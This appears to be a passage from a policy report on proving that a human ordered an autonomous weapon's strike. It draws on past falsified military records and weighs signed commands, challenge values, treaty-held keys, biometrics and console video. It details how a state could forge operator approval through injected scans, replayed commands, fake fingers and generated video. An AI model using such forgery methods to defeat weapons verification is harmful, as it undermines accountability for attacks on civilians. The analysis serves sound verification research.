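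Staff at headquarters then wrote up the patrols' accounts and routinely embellished them with standard phrases that showed compliance with the rules of engagement, even when an attack had been lawful. Military lawyers explained what a report needed to contain, and soldiers learned to describe events accordingly. In one case someone inserted words and attributed them to a witness who apparently never said them.

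Intelligence reports could have provided a separate account, but one intelligence specialist told the inquiry that officers checked his for consistency with the operational reports before his reports left the unit. A commander might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although both repeated the same patrol's story.

Brereton identified 25 current or former members of the armed forces as alleged perpetrators or accessories, and concluded that more senior commanders had not known of the crimes. According to IGADF, a later official inquiry also found that those commanders neither knew of the crimes nor reasonably suspected them. In *Afghanistan inquiry about more than ‘outside the wire’ killings by a few*, the defense analyst Shoebridge (2020) argues that secrecy within small patrols is not enough to explain the concealment. He points out that report writers knew which phrases to use,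 and that officers and lawyers obstructed investigations. Both accounts can be right, because staff can help to hide a killing without knowing that it was a crime.

Afghans complained at the time, but officers tended to dismiss the complaints. In one case, the official summary described a man "displaying hostile intent by manoeuvring" against the soldiers' cordon. Tribal elders alleged that the soldiers had shot a local civilian. The officer who assessed the complaint concluded that the elders wanted to discredit the coalition and get compensation. The inquiry later had a video of the killing.

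Insiders brought the case to light after the mission had ended. The special operations commander hired a sociologist to review his organization's culture, and insiders told her the rumors but said they had witnessed nothing themselves. The commander took the matter to the chief of the army, who requested the inquiry. Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses, whose statements prosecutors could not use against them. Brereton thinks the witnesses would probably have stayed silent without this immunity. Soldiers' private helmet cameras also exposed at least one apparent war crime.

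### Insiders, second records and outside observers

| Case | When staff or soldiers created the false entry | Who took part | Time until exposure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Planned before takeoff, recorded after the strike | Navigators, radar crews, reporting staff and cleared officials | About four years, from March 1969 to 1973 |
| North Vietnam | After the aircraft returned | Operations officers and the wing's analysts | About a month, from 23 January to 25 February 1972 |
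| Afghanistan | At the scene, then at headquarters | Patrol members, with staff who were often unaware | About seven years, from 2009 to 2016 |

An insider first exposed each case. Knight and Franks worked on the records, and their superiors needed them to produce the false paperwork. They did not order the raids or drop the bombs. Both American cases reached Congress through letters to a senator, outside the military chain of command.

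An insider who stays within that chain may achieve much less. A former British special forces officer, known as N1466, told a public inquiry that he reported suspected executions of Afghan detainees to the director of special forces, who ordered only a review of tactics (Dawn, *Ex-officer tells inquiry UK military committed 'war crimes' in Afghanistan*). He became suspicious in 2011 but did not approach military police investigators until January 2015, according to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan (2024).

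Other records mostly helped investigators after someone had come forward. The memorandum on Cambodia contradicted Laird's denial, and the accurate mission reports became part of Lavelle's defense. Commanders had a reason to keep accurate information, since they needed to know what their aircraft had hit. An army that forged operators' commands would likewise want to know what its weapons had done on their own, if only to correct faults. Its engineers would probably keep true logs, which an insider might be able to copy.

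People outside the armed forces often knew the truth first. The North Vietnamese knew that bombs were falling on their troops in Cambodia, though they did not admit having troops there. Their gunners knew when they had held their fire. Afghan villagers knew that some of the dead had been unarmed. Outsiders lose much of this advantage when an attack is autonomous. A villager can testify that the vehicle in the invented engagement carried a family, but can't see whether an operator pressed a button at 14:03:08.0. Establishing that would require other evidence, such as an intercept of the radio link.

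### What software would change

Franks was a young analyst filling in a routine form, and nobody had chosen him for his discretion. A forgery program would replace the people who did that paperwork. The state would still need a few programmers, but it could choose them for their loyalty.

A secret is less likely to survive when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that the secret survives four years is 0.99 to the 800th power, or about 0.03 percent. If ten people know, it is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67 percent.

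The 1 percent figure is invented, and real people don't act independently. The secret at Udorn lasted a month, while Australian soldiers kept theirs for years out of loyalty and fear for their careers. Who is involved can therefore matter more than how many people are involved. But an army that automates its forgeries can both involve fewer people and choose them more carefully.

Software would also give a whistleblower better evidence. Franks could describe what the analysts did, but investigators struggled to prove that particular reports were false. A programmer who copied the forgery program could show exactly how it worked, and perhaps which attack records it had altered. The state would also need the program before the first attack, so its developers would have more time to reconsider.

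The operators named in the records are another risk for the state. The program would use their identity codes, perhaps without their knowledge, and an operator who found out could deny having given the command. This would help expose the fabrication only if someone showed the operator the record, or if an examiner could interview the operator without a superior in the room.

The Brereton report recommended that soldiers have a safe way to report suspected crimes outside the chain of command. A treaty could similarly let programmers and operators report directly to the treaty organization, with protection against prosecution for what they disclosed. Such a channel might be more useful than another sensor on the weapon for exposing a forgery that only ten people know about, but states that already object to international scrutiny of their investigations would probably resist it.

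### The deceptions that nobody exposed

All of these deceptions were exposed. Suppose armed forces had falsified records in 100 campaigns, and only insiders ever exposed any. Every known case would involve an insider, whether insiders had exposed 90 or only three. The history therefore shows that insiders can expose a false record, but not how often they do.

The known cases also come from countries where a sergeant could write to a senator, or where a judge could compel soldiers to testify. In a state without an independent legislature, courts or press, the same letter might only have sent the sergeant to prison. Even Brereton, who had four years and wide legal powers, thought witnesses had probably deceived his inquiry in some cases.

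Forgeries that need few people are probably the most underrepresented among exposed cases, because they leave fewer potential witnesses. The absence of a whistleblower is therefore weak evidence that records are true, since there might also be none if a handful of carefully chosen programmers had falsified them.

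## Signing the operator's command

An examiner who can't rely on a whistleblower has to look for flaws in the record itself, starting with the command. In the Gubrud-Altmann scheme, the command is an entry in a data stream, and the state's software can write such an entry at any time. A signed command is harder to fabricate because signing requires a secret key. How much harder depends on what the signature covers and who controls the key.

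### The fields of a signed command

If the command in the invented engagement consisted only of the word "fire" and a signature, the signature would be just as valid for any other drone, target or day. The command needs more fields, and the console has to sign them all together so that changing any one of them invalidates the signature.

| Field | Content in the invented engagement | What it prevents |
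|---|---|---|
| Target image hash | Hash of the image that reached the console at 14:03:06.0 | Using an order about one image to justify an attack on another |
| Weapon identity | Drone 17 | Using one order to account for shots by two drones |
| Action | Fire one missile at the point marked in the image | Passing off an order to follow the vehicle as an order to destroy it |
| Time | 14:03:08.0 | Changing the time after signing |
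| Counter | 212 | Removing or adding a command without leaving a gap or a duplicate number |
| Challenge value | 58213 | Using a command older than the number |

The image hash ties the order to a single frame. Even two frames of the same parked truck have different hashes, because camera noise changes a few pixels. An operator who signs a blank order at 13:00 can't include the hash of an image that the drone will take an hour later. Because the frame may show several vehicles, the action field also has to contain the marked point. But one wrong bit on a noisy radio link changes the hash, so the weapon may have to send the frame again before the operator can give a valid command.

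The counter goes up by one with each command. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a treaty-monitoring device from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that puts such a counter in all its signed data. A counter can also expose missing records. If the treaty organization has 40 commands from a console and the latest is number 43, it can ask for the other three. The counter can't reveal an attack if nobody entered a command at the console.

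The time is the weakest field. The signature shows that nobody changed 14:03:08.0 after the console signed it, but that time came from the console's clock, which the state can set. A backdated command therefore passes this check unless its time conflicts with one from a clock outside the state's control.

### How the challenge value defeats replay

Copying a valid approval is an old method of forgery. In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura (1990) points out that someone can easily photocopy a handwritten signature and attach it to a contract that its owner never signed. Omura proposes making each digital signature depend on the message and a time stamp, but this protection is weaker against a state that controls the clocks used for its time stamps.

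If the state copies last Tuesday's order to strike a truck and the image from that day, the image hash still matches, and so does the weapon identity if the same drone flew both missions. But the old challenge value, 40977, shows that the order is a replay, and the state can't change that number without signing the command again.

In the invented engagement, the drone sends the number 58213 along with the target image. When the signed command arrives, the drone's computer checks the signature and the number, then marks the number as used so that it can't be used again. Sending the number with the image adds almost no time. If the console had to request one after the operator pressed the button, the request and reply would add 1.2 seconds on a link that takes 0.6 seconds each way.

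A five-digit number is too short for real use. Without the image hash, an army could have the console sign 100,000 commands before the mission, one for each possible number, and have the software release the one that matches. Real systems commonly use numbers of up to 39 digits, which gives too many possibilities to sign in advance.

A glass box on the weapon should generate the number. If the state programs the drone to choose it, the state can pick 58213 in the morning and have an operator sign in advance. The state can also write into the weapon's log that today's number was 40977. Inspectors could load a secret starting value into the box, which would use it to calculate every number, and the treaty organization could later recalculate the number for any attack.

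This rule would also block honest orders signed before a mission, such as the fifty orders for bridges that an officer has studied, because the officer doesn't yet have the weapons' numbers. A treaty that allowed such orders would need a separate type of command for them, marked with the true time of signing.

Even a trustworthy challenge value establishes only the earliest time the command could have been signed. The value stays on the console after the missile has left, so an operator can still sign a command containing 58213 at 14:03:20. Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* lists delay, along with alteration and repetition, as something to rule out. Ruling out delay requires outside evidence of when the command arrived.

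### Showing the operator what the signature covers

European payment law deals with a similar problem. Since September 2019, European Union rules have required banks to tie the approval of most online payments to a specific amount and payee, and to make the customer aware of both. Suppose a customer approves a payment of 180 euros to a plumber. If malicious software on the customer's computer changes the amount to 1,800 euros or substitutes another account, the approval becomes invalid. If the approval hadn't specified an amount and payee, the software could have used it to send any amount to any account.

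A signature that covers only the word "fire" could be attached to a different action or target. Including the action and the target in the signature prevents this, but the operator also has to see what is being signed. A bank customer can read "180 euros", whereas an operator can't recognize a target from the 64-character hash of its picture and has to rely on the console's software to supply the right one. The software could show the operator a military truck but put the hash of a picture of a family car into the command. The operator would then sign an order to attack the car, believing it was for the truck.

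Some banks give customers a small card reader with its own screen, which malicious software on the computer can't alter. An army could similarly let the glass box drive the operator's display, so that the box hashes exactly the picture it shows. A cheaper option is to point the second camera at both the screen and the operator's hands. The examiner could then compare the film with the signed image, though the state might have doctored the film before the glass box sealed it.

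A correct display doesn't prevent nominal approval. Bank customers approve fraudulent payments even when they can see the amount and the payee, because a caller has talked them into it.

### The state's own key

Suppose the command has all six fields, the challenge value is unpredictable, and the drone fires on its own. A forgery program on the console receives the image and the number 58213 at 14:03:06.0. It waits two seconds to imitate a person, fills in the fields, and sends them to the chip that holds the secret key. The chip signs whatever it receives. The command reaches the drone at 14:03:08.6 and passes every check because its signature is genuine.

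Digital signatures work well between a bank and a customer because the two have different interests and the customer controls the means of approval. In an army, the state issues the key, owns the console and gives orders to the person who uses it, so signatures do little to stop the army from fabricating an operator's approval. They are still worth having because they stop an enemy from sending commands to the army's drones.

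The state could also want to disown a genuine signature. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes this problem in the monitoring of nuclear tests, where a government could always say that the official responsible for a signed message had defected and forged it. Similarly, a state whose operator had knowingly ordered an unlawful strike could blame a stolen key. Good key management has to make it difficult both to forge a signature and to disown a genuine one.

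### Simmons's two signatures

Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia spent nearly two decades on this kind of problem. To check a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union would have placed seismometers on each other's territory. The country that wants the readings (the monitor) fears that the country where the instrument is buried (the host) will alter them. The host fears that the instrument will also send out secrets, so it wants to read every message.

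With ordinary encryption, these demands conflict, because the key the host needs to read the messages would also let it forge the readings. *A New Family of Authentication Protocols* (Anderson, Bergadano et al.) describes an early solution that the company TRW designed in the 1970s for sensors in missile silos. A Russian device would encrypt each message, and an American device would encrypt the result. Once all parties had logged the message, each side would release its key so that everyone could read it. Neither side could have produced the logged message alone, because it didn't yet have the other's key.

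The order of these steps is essential because once the keys are public, anyone can encrypt a false message, and only the log distinguishes it from a real one. Anderson and colleagues found the same weakness in their own protocol, which uses a new secret codeword for each message. Once all the codewords are known, someone can paste false content into the record. One of their remedies is to have a notary sign a hash of the last codeword together with a transcript.

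With public-key cryptography, no one has to release the key afterwards. The host can have the public key from the start and check every message before it leaves the country, but cannot forge one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper, recommends this method for treaties with many members.

The designers also had to protect the secret key. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, they put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. The package had to generate its keys internally after both sides had sealed it, so that no official could defect with a key.

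Simmons's finished scheme chains two or more authentication channels, one from each party. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) reports that all the parties would have to collude to forge a message without detection, and that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. An outside arbiter can also accept the data. Simmons called this a complete technical solution.

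If the scheme were applied to a drone, one chip from the state and one from the treaty organization would sign each command. The state couldn't produce the organization's signature months later, and the organization couldn't invent an order to embarrass the state.

### Why the scheme transfers only in part

Simmons's result depends on the paper's opening assumption that the opportunities for deception "lie only in the manipulation of the data itself". This is nearly true for a seismometer in concrete. To get a misleading reading without touching the data, the host would have to change how the ground moves. The host might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but this takes a lot of digging.

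Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the test-ban treaty's monitoring network combines data security with a comparison of each station's signals against those of other stations. If one station's data show no explosion while its neighbors record a strong one, analysts will notice.

A console detects that the electrical contact under a button has closed, whether or not a soldier pressed it. The state can order the soldier to press the button, or have a technician run a wire to the contact so that a program can close the circuit at 14:03:08.0 with nobody at the console. Both chips would then sign a false command, and no station in another country records button presses.

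The second signature still protects the data once they have entered the chips. A state that wants to insert a command has to use the button at the time of the attack, on equipment that foreign inspectors have examined. A local unit that decides an hour later to cover up a mistake would be too late to insert one, as long as the organization's chip has its own clock.

The inspectors also need to trust the equipment. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes one method, in which one side builds several devices and the other chooses a sample to take apart. If the state builds ten chips and rigs one, and inspectors pick nine at random to dismantle, the rigged chip has a one in ten chance of going into the console. If the state rigs all ten, inspectors who can recognize a rigged chip should find out at once.

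Who has held a device matters as well as who made it. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz classifies equipment by which party last had sole control of it, regardless of its maker. By this standard, a chip that inspectors install on an army base and leave there for six months counts as the state's equipment again, unless a seal shows that nobody has opened it.

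States have tested foreign devices at sensitive sites. In *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*, Brotz, Connolly and colleagues describe a trial that Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States ran at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. One of the European partners supplied a monitoring device designed by Sandia, and the plant ran its own security checks on it. The trial was a peacetime exercise among friendly countries, and an army at war would have more reason to refuse a foreign chip in the console that controls its drones.

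### Four ways to hold the keys

The simplest arrangement is for the army to make the keys, lock one in each console and give the treaty organization the public keys. The army can replace a lost key within hours and needs no foreign equipment. But the army can also sign whatever it wants. Omura writes that the best attack on keys delivered by courier is to buy them from the courier, and a state that employs the courier can get them without buying them.

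Personal tokens would make commands harder to forge. Gubrud and Altmann suggest physical keys for the operator and the commander. A token could be a small device that creates a secret key, never releases it, and signs one command each time the operator touches the device. To insert a command, the forger would need the operator's help or token, so each forgery would involve one more person who might reveal it.

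However, someone has to certify which token belongs to whom. Omura assigns this to a certification center and assumes that people identify themselves to it honestly. If the army runs the center, it can register a second token in the same operator's name and keep it. To prevent this, the treaty organization would have to register the tokens itself, with the operators present, and armies would hesitate to show a foreign body who flies their drones. Soldiers also take shortcuts, such as leaving a token in the console for a whole shift. If the token has no button of its own, the software can then use it at any time. A fingerprint lock would help only if the token checked the finger for every command.

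The treaty organization could use a second key in two ways. It could approve each command from its headquarters, but no army is likely to accept this, because it would give the organization a live view of the war and a veto over every shot. Or it could put its key into a sealed chip at the console, which would sign automatically without contacting anyone. The chip could destroy its key when it detects tampering, as Sandia's monitoring device does. The treaty would then have to settle whether the drone can fire when the chip fails. If the second signature is required, a fault in a foreign chip could stop the army from firing its drones, but if it is optional, the state could blame a failed chip for any attack that lacks the signature.

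The host would also suspect that the chip was being used to spy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how a signature can hide a message. If two different signatures are both valid for the same command, a chip can send one secret bit with every command by using one signature to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and someone who checks the signature sees nothing wrong. Some signature methods can hide far more than one bit in each signature.

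A message can be hidden in a digital signature that contains a random number. This problem came up in an American plan to move 100 missiles around among 1,000 silos, with Russian sensors reporting whether each silo was full. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. In a drone console, hidden bits might reveal the unit or its rough position. The chapter recommends a method such as RSA, in which the signature contains no random number.

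A state could also change the keys at regular intervals and erase the old ones. At midnight on Monday, for example, the console would calculate Tuesday's key from Monday's, using a method that can't be reversed, and then delete Monday's. After that, even the state couldn't sign a command dated Monday. This would be most useful where the hash stays on the base until an inspector collects it. But an outsider can't verify the deletion, and if the state copied Monday's key beforehand, it could sign commands for Monday forever. The key would therefore have to stay in a glass box from which nobody can read it. Changing the key daily also leaves the state the rest of the day to forge a command, and backdating one needs only twelve seconds.

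The challenge value blocks replayed and post-dated commands under all these arrangements, as long as the state can't choose or predict it. They differ in how they deal with inserted and backdated commands:

| Who holds the key | Inserted command | Backdated command |
|---|---|---|
| The state, in each console | Survives | Survives |
| The operator, on a personal token | Survives if the forger has the token, a duplicate registration or the operator's help | Survives if the operator cooperates |
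| The state and the treaty organization, in separate chips | Survives if the forger imitates the button press during the attack | Survives if the organization's chip relies on the state's clock |
| The state, with a new key each day | Survives until the console erases the key, or indefinitely if someone copied it | Same as for an inserted command |

A treaty could combine these methods. The strongest combination is probably a personal token and a sealed chip that has its own clock and changes its key often. A forger would then need the operator's token and would have to act during the attack. This combination would also require an army to accept the most foreign interference.

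### Records that outlast their algorithms

Altmann expects the treaty organization to ask for a record within about a year, but disputes can last much longer. People still argue about Lavelle's 1972 strike reports. A signature on an engagement record might have to convince someone decades later, when the cryptography behind it may no longer be secure.

On 5 December 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, which the American standards agency NIST chose to resist attacks by quantum computers.

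Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. After receiving a briefing, Prince advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. His advice is a precaution and doesn't show that either method is broken. It would apply to both the toy signature with the number 33, which was a small version of RSA, and Sandia's monitoring device, which signs its data with elliptic curves.

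A weak signature algorithm makes little difference if the state holds all the keys, since it can already sign anything. It matters more if the treaty organization holds one. If the state can calculate that secret key from the public key, it can produce both signatures itself, and the second chip no longer protects anything. A weak algorithm could also make it more plausible for the state to disown a genuine command, because an enemy might have forged it.

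The seal limits the damage if someone breaks the signature algorithm. If the record contained the signed command when the glass box hashed it, and the treaty organization has the hash, a forger who breaks the algorithm in 2030 can't put a new command into a record from 2026 as long as the hash function remains secure. The glass box could calculate two hashes with different functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

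The signature has to be renewed as signing algorithms weaken. In 2027, for example, the treaty organization could bundle the hash, the old signatures and the public keys with the date, and sign the bundle with a newer algorithm. If that algorithm began to look weak in 2040, the organization would add the new date and sign everything again with a stronger one. An examiner in 2050 would start with the latest signature, which shows that the bundle existed in 2040, and work back to the original command.

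Each signature has to be renewed before its algorithm fails, or the new signature may only preserve a forgery. Nobody can be sure when an algorithm will fail or whether it already has. Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found have always existed, so a state could have discovered them earlier and kept them secret. It's safer to renew early, and to sign each command with two algorithms of different types from the start.

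New algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that in December the National Security Agency called for American security systems to change algorithms faster and be prepared to change them again.

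This advice creates a difficulty for a glass box. Inspectors can trust the box because they have compared its software with an approved copy. A box that accepts new algorithms also accepts new software, which could include a forgery program, so inspectors would have to repeat the comparison after each update. If the army updated the box during a war without waiting for them, the examiner would have to treat every later signature from that box as the state's own.

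## Showing that a particular person gave the command

A signature on a command doesn't show who used the signing key. A biometric check can connect the key to a particular person by comparing their finger, face or iris with a sample recorded earlier. Most devices use such checks to give someone access, which connects that person to a command too loosely for an engagement record.

### From a login to a single command

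Suppose the operator in the invented engagement touches a fingerprint reader at 08:00, and the console stays unlocked until the shift ends at 16:00. At 14:03:08.0, while the operator is at lunch, the console's software can sign a command in the operator's name. The fingerprint match in the record would be real but six hours old.

Android phones already offer a stricter arrangement. According to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*, an app can let one fingerprint unlock a secret key for a period of time, or it can require the user to authorize each use of the key separately. A drone console could work the second way:

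1. The drone sends the target image and the challenge value 58213.
2. The console fills in the command and passes it to a chip, which holds the operator's secret key and template (the stored description of the operator's fingerprint).
3. The chip displays the target and the action, and waits.
4. The operator touches a reader built into the fire button.
5. If the finger matches the template, the chip signs this one command, adds a note that a match occurred, and locks the key again.

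Putting the identity reader in the command button lets a single touch identify the operator and give the order. A different command needs another touch. Gubrud and Altmann suggested something similar, "handshaking" between operator and system to confirm an attack, but didn't say how it would work.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for American government agencies, likewise require a fresh sample for every authentication and allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device. They also require the device to erase the sample afterward. Erasing it protects the user's privacy but would leave an examiner with only the chip's note. An engagement record could instead keep an encrypted copy of the scan. Two touches of the same finger practically never produce identical scans, so finding the same scan in two records would reveal that it had been copied. A forger could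 avoid this by distorting the copy slightly.

### How many genuine commands the check would refuse

A biometric system gives each comparison a similarity score and accepts scores above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it rejects. If the operator's finger usually scores around 80 and a stranger's around 10, a threshold of 50 separates most of their scores. Raising it to 70 would keep out a few more strangers but also reject the operator more often, for example when the finger is wet.

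NIST's guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5 percent. Measured false non-match rates are mostly much lower. The table shows results from NIST tests and how many of a thousand genuine commands would fail to match if the operator had one try at each. When a test covers several datasets or products, the table gives a range.

| Check | False match rate | False non-match rate | Refused commands per 1,000 |
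|---|---|---|---|
| Right index finger | 1 in 10,000 | 0.40–0.62% | 4–6 |
| Left middle finger | 1 in 10,000 | 0.39–1.53% | 4–15 |
| Both index fingers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12–0.15% | 1–2 |
| Both irises, best product in 2018 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.57% | 6 |
| Face, webcam at a border crossing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% (best) to 4.70% (median) | 3–47 |
| Face, unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% (best) to 13.17% (median) | 33–132 |

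The fingerprint figures come from NIST's *Proprietary Fingerprint Template (PFT) Evaluation III*, which tested software from the French company IDEMIA in June 2026 on flat prints from police files in Arizona and Los Angeles County. The face figures are NIST's results as of October 2026, as summarized in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a company that took part. The iris figure is older, from Quinn, Grother and Matey (2018), *IREX IX Part One*. NIST's current iris test measures a harder task, finding one person among 500,000. One product NIST reported on in May 2026 missed 0.51 percent of people using both eyes and 1.2 percent using one, at a setting that gave a false alarm in 1 percent of searches for people who weren't in the database.

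At a false non-match rate of 0.62 percent, the check would refuse about six of every thousand genuine commands (1,000 × 0.0062). The chance that it would accept all thousand is 0.9938 to the 1,000th power, or about 0.2 percent. An army that adopted the check would have to expect it to block some lawful attacks.

Biometric checks at a console would probably do worse than they did in these tests. In the kiosk pictures, many people look down and some faces are partly outside the frame, as might happen with an operator bent over a screen. NIST finds that iris searches tend to fail when the person is blinking, moving or looking away. Soldiers' sweat and gloves could also interfere with fingerprint scans.

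A second try would help, but failures aren't independent, because a finger with a fresh cut may fail every time. Two tries at 0.62 percent would therefore both fail more often than once in about 26,000 commands, the rate if failures were independent. Using two fingers is safer. In NIST's *Comparison to MINEX III*, which used other software and prints, combining both index fingers reduced the false non-match rate from 0.17 percent to 0.0008 percent.

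The operator may not have time for another try. IDEMIA's software took about half a second to turn a print into a template on a server processor, a quarter of the two seconds between the image and the command in the invented engagement. The iris product from May 2026 took 3.5 seconds, longer than the whole engagement. NIST's guidelines also require a system to impose a delay of at least 30 seconds after five failures in a row, or after ten if it can detect fakes.

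Armies would therefore insist on an override for when the fingerprint reader rejects an operator's finger. NIST requires an alternative to biometrics for ordinary users too. But a state could exploit the override by claiming that an operator used it to order a shot the weapon fired autonomously. The record should at least label any command given through the override as lacking a match, so that nobody later counts it as biometric evidence.

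### Fake fingers and injected data

Someone can defeat a biometric check by presenting a fake, such as a silicone finger or a photograph of a face. Security engineers call this a presentation attack. Fingerprints are not hard to obtain, because people leave them on things they touch. Many sensors are designed to detect fakes, for example by measuring signs of a pulse or depth. NIST recommends that fewer than 7 percent of fakes get through, which is a lenient standard for a device used to authorize missile launches.

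In an injection attack, the forger bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the connection or software behind it. Even a sensor that recognizes silicone perfectly can't prevent this, because no silicone touches it. Defenses include a sensor that signs its own data and software that proves it is unmodified. These defenses are becoming routine. In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, added injection attacks to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

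A corporal who wants to use an absent colleague's console might try to fool its fingerprint reader with a fake finger. A state would have little reason to use one, because its own engineers built the console and can inject a scan or just the result "match." If the treaty organization supplied a sealed reader that signed its scans, injection would become much harder, and a fake finger would become useful to the state.

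### Why a low false match rate settles little

A fingerprint reader with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 wrongly accepts about one in 10,000 strangers who present their own fingers. The rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, so a low rate is not strong evidence against forgery. NIST gives this limitation as a reason not to rely on biometrics alone.

Suppose the system accepts the real operator 99.5 percent of the time and a stranger 0.01 percent of the time. A match is then 9,950 times as likely if the operator touched the reader as if a random stranger did. Now suppose the drone fired on its own, and an officer ordered the real operator to touch the reader at 14:03:20. The system still accepts the operator 99.5 percent of the time, just as it would if the operator had given the command to fire, so the match does not help the examiner tell the two cases apart. This would be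 true even if the false match rate were zero.

A state that runs the system can produce a fingerprint match without the operator. It can store a technician's fingerprint under the operator's name, so that the system accepts the technician as the operator. It can also lower the match threshold until any finger passes. Android offers some protection against added fingerprints. By default, adding one invalidates keys that only a biometric can unlock, but the app's developer can turn this off. Android's documentation also warns that requiring user authentication protects against software compromised after the key is created, but not before or during its creation. A state that makes its own consoles can compromise the software before the key is created.

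The treaty organization could close most of these routes by registering each operator in person and storing the fingerprint templates in a sealed chip. It still couldn't stop an officer from ordering a soldier to give the command, but the fingerprint check means the state needs that particular soldier at that console after the drone has issued its challenge value.

### Recognizing a pilot by the controls

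A record of how someone moved a drone's controls in the minutes before an attack might be harder to forge than a fingerprint scan, because an officer can order someone to touch the scanner after the weapon has fired, when it is too late to fly the drone again.

Shoufan, Al-Angari and colleagues (2018), in *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals*, asked 20 trained pilots to fly a research drone along three different paths. They recorded the signals for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust, which tilt the drone forward or sideways, turn it and make it climb. They then trained several programs to recognize the pilots from simple features of these signals. The most accurate, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, identified the right pilot about 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Accuracy depended on the path, and some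 of the four signals identified pilots better than others.

Three years later, some of the same researchers combined the four control signals with 15 readings from motion sensors on the drone (Alkadi, Al-Ameri and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying drone operator by deep learning and ensemble learning*). A neural network that processes data in sequence identified 19 users with 97 percent accuracy. But when someone other than those 19 flew the drone, the network recognized the person as an intruder only 73 percent of the time on average.

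For an examiner, the 73 percent is the more worrying figure. Telling 19 known pilots apart assumes that the right person is among them. The examiner can't assume that, since the named operator may have been nowhere near the console. At these rates, the method would attribute about 30 of every 1,000 flights by known pilots to the wrong pilot, and about 270 of every 1,000 flights by outsiders to a known pilot.

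The method also needs samples from every pilot, and it works only when the pilot directly commands the drone, as the survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) points out. An operator who clicks on a map and lets the autopilot fly leaves little to recognize. The army would also hold most of the samples. Inspectors could instead watch each operator fly in a simulator, though operators may fly differently in a relaxed session in front of visitors than in combat.

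All these experiments dealt with people flying drones. A forger can use software to imitate a human pilot. A simple autopilot might be detectable because its flight is too regular. *Race Against the Machine* (2023), a collection of racing-drone flights, kept its human-piloted flights at full length because they varied more than the autonomous ones. But a forger can easily add variation, and programs that imitate human mouse movements are already common in online fraud.

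*DP-GAN* (2023) comes closer to what a forger would need. It had too few recordings to identify pilots reliably, so it trained one neural network, the generator, to make realistic flight data, and another to recognize pilots with the help of that data. The generator learned how control commands relate to the drone's tilt over time. The combined system identified pilots with 94 percent accuracy in natural conditions and 97 percent in constrained ones, but these figures don't measure how often a fake would pass for a particular pilot. Still, a forged stick record has to match how the drone moved, and a generator that has learned this relationship solves much of that problem. An army could train one on years of recordings of the operator it wants to imitate.

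Even a perfect match would show only who was flying at 14:02, not who gave the command to fire. The same person could have been holding the sticks at 14:03:09.0 when the software fired without a command. The command may be a short cursor movement and one button press, which is far less data than the researchers had.

### What the console video is worth

The second camera in the Gubrud-Altmann scheme films the moment missing from the stick record. When Gubrud and Altmann proposed it in 2013, forging the film would have taken an actor and an editor, or visual effects. As of 2026, anyone can use a video generator to make short, realistic clips from a photograph and a description. A console is also an easy scene to fake because the camera doesn't move, the lighting hardly changes, and a view of hands avoids the small facial movements that often reveal a fake. The army would also have thousands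 of hours of real film from the same chair to train a generator on.

Programs that detect generated video exist, but examiners shouldn't rely heavily on them. They are trained to recognize the traces that known generators leave, and they tend to do worse on compressed video or video from generators they weren't trained on. A state could build its own generator and keep it secret. It could also run each forgery through the public detectors and use only versions that pass. Ordinary noise reduction can also make genuine video look artificial to a detector, and a false accusation would discredit the treaty organization.

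Comparing the film with the rest of the record gives more useful evidence. The film should match the signed image and show the finger reaching the button when the console logs the press. The screen's light on the operator's hands should also change when the image changes. A careless forger will get some of these details wrong, but a careful one can use software to check them all before the glass box seals the film.

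A camera that signs each frame would stop someone from replacing the footage later, but it has the same two weaknesses as a fingerprint reader. The state can inject frames behind the lens, or it can play false footage on a screen in front of the lens. The state can also backdate a command by replaying the earlier images to a real operator. A detector of generated video would not catch this, because none of the video was generated.

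A random prompt guards against the reuse of old film. The console might show a blue square at an unpredictable place on its edge, and the operator would have to touch it on camera before firing. If the square's position were derived from the challenge value, the examiner could calculate where it should have been. But a state could film a soldier touching every possible place and use software to pick the right clip. It could also generate video of the movement live. Software can already replace a face during a video call, and generating hands at a desk shouldn't be much harder.

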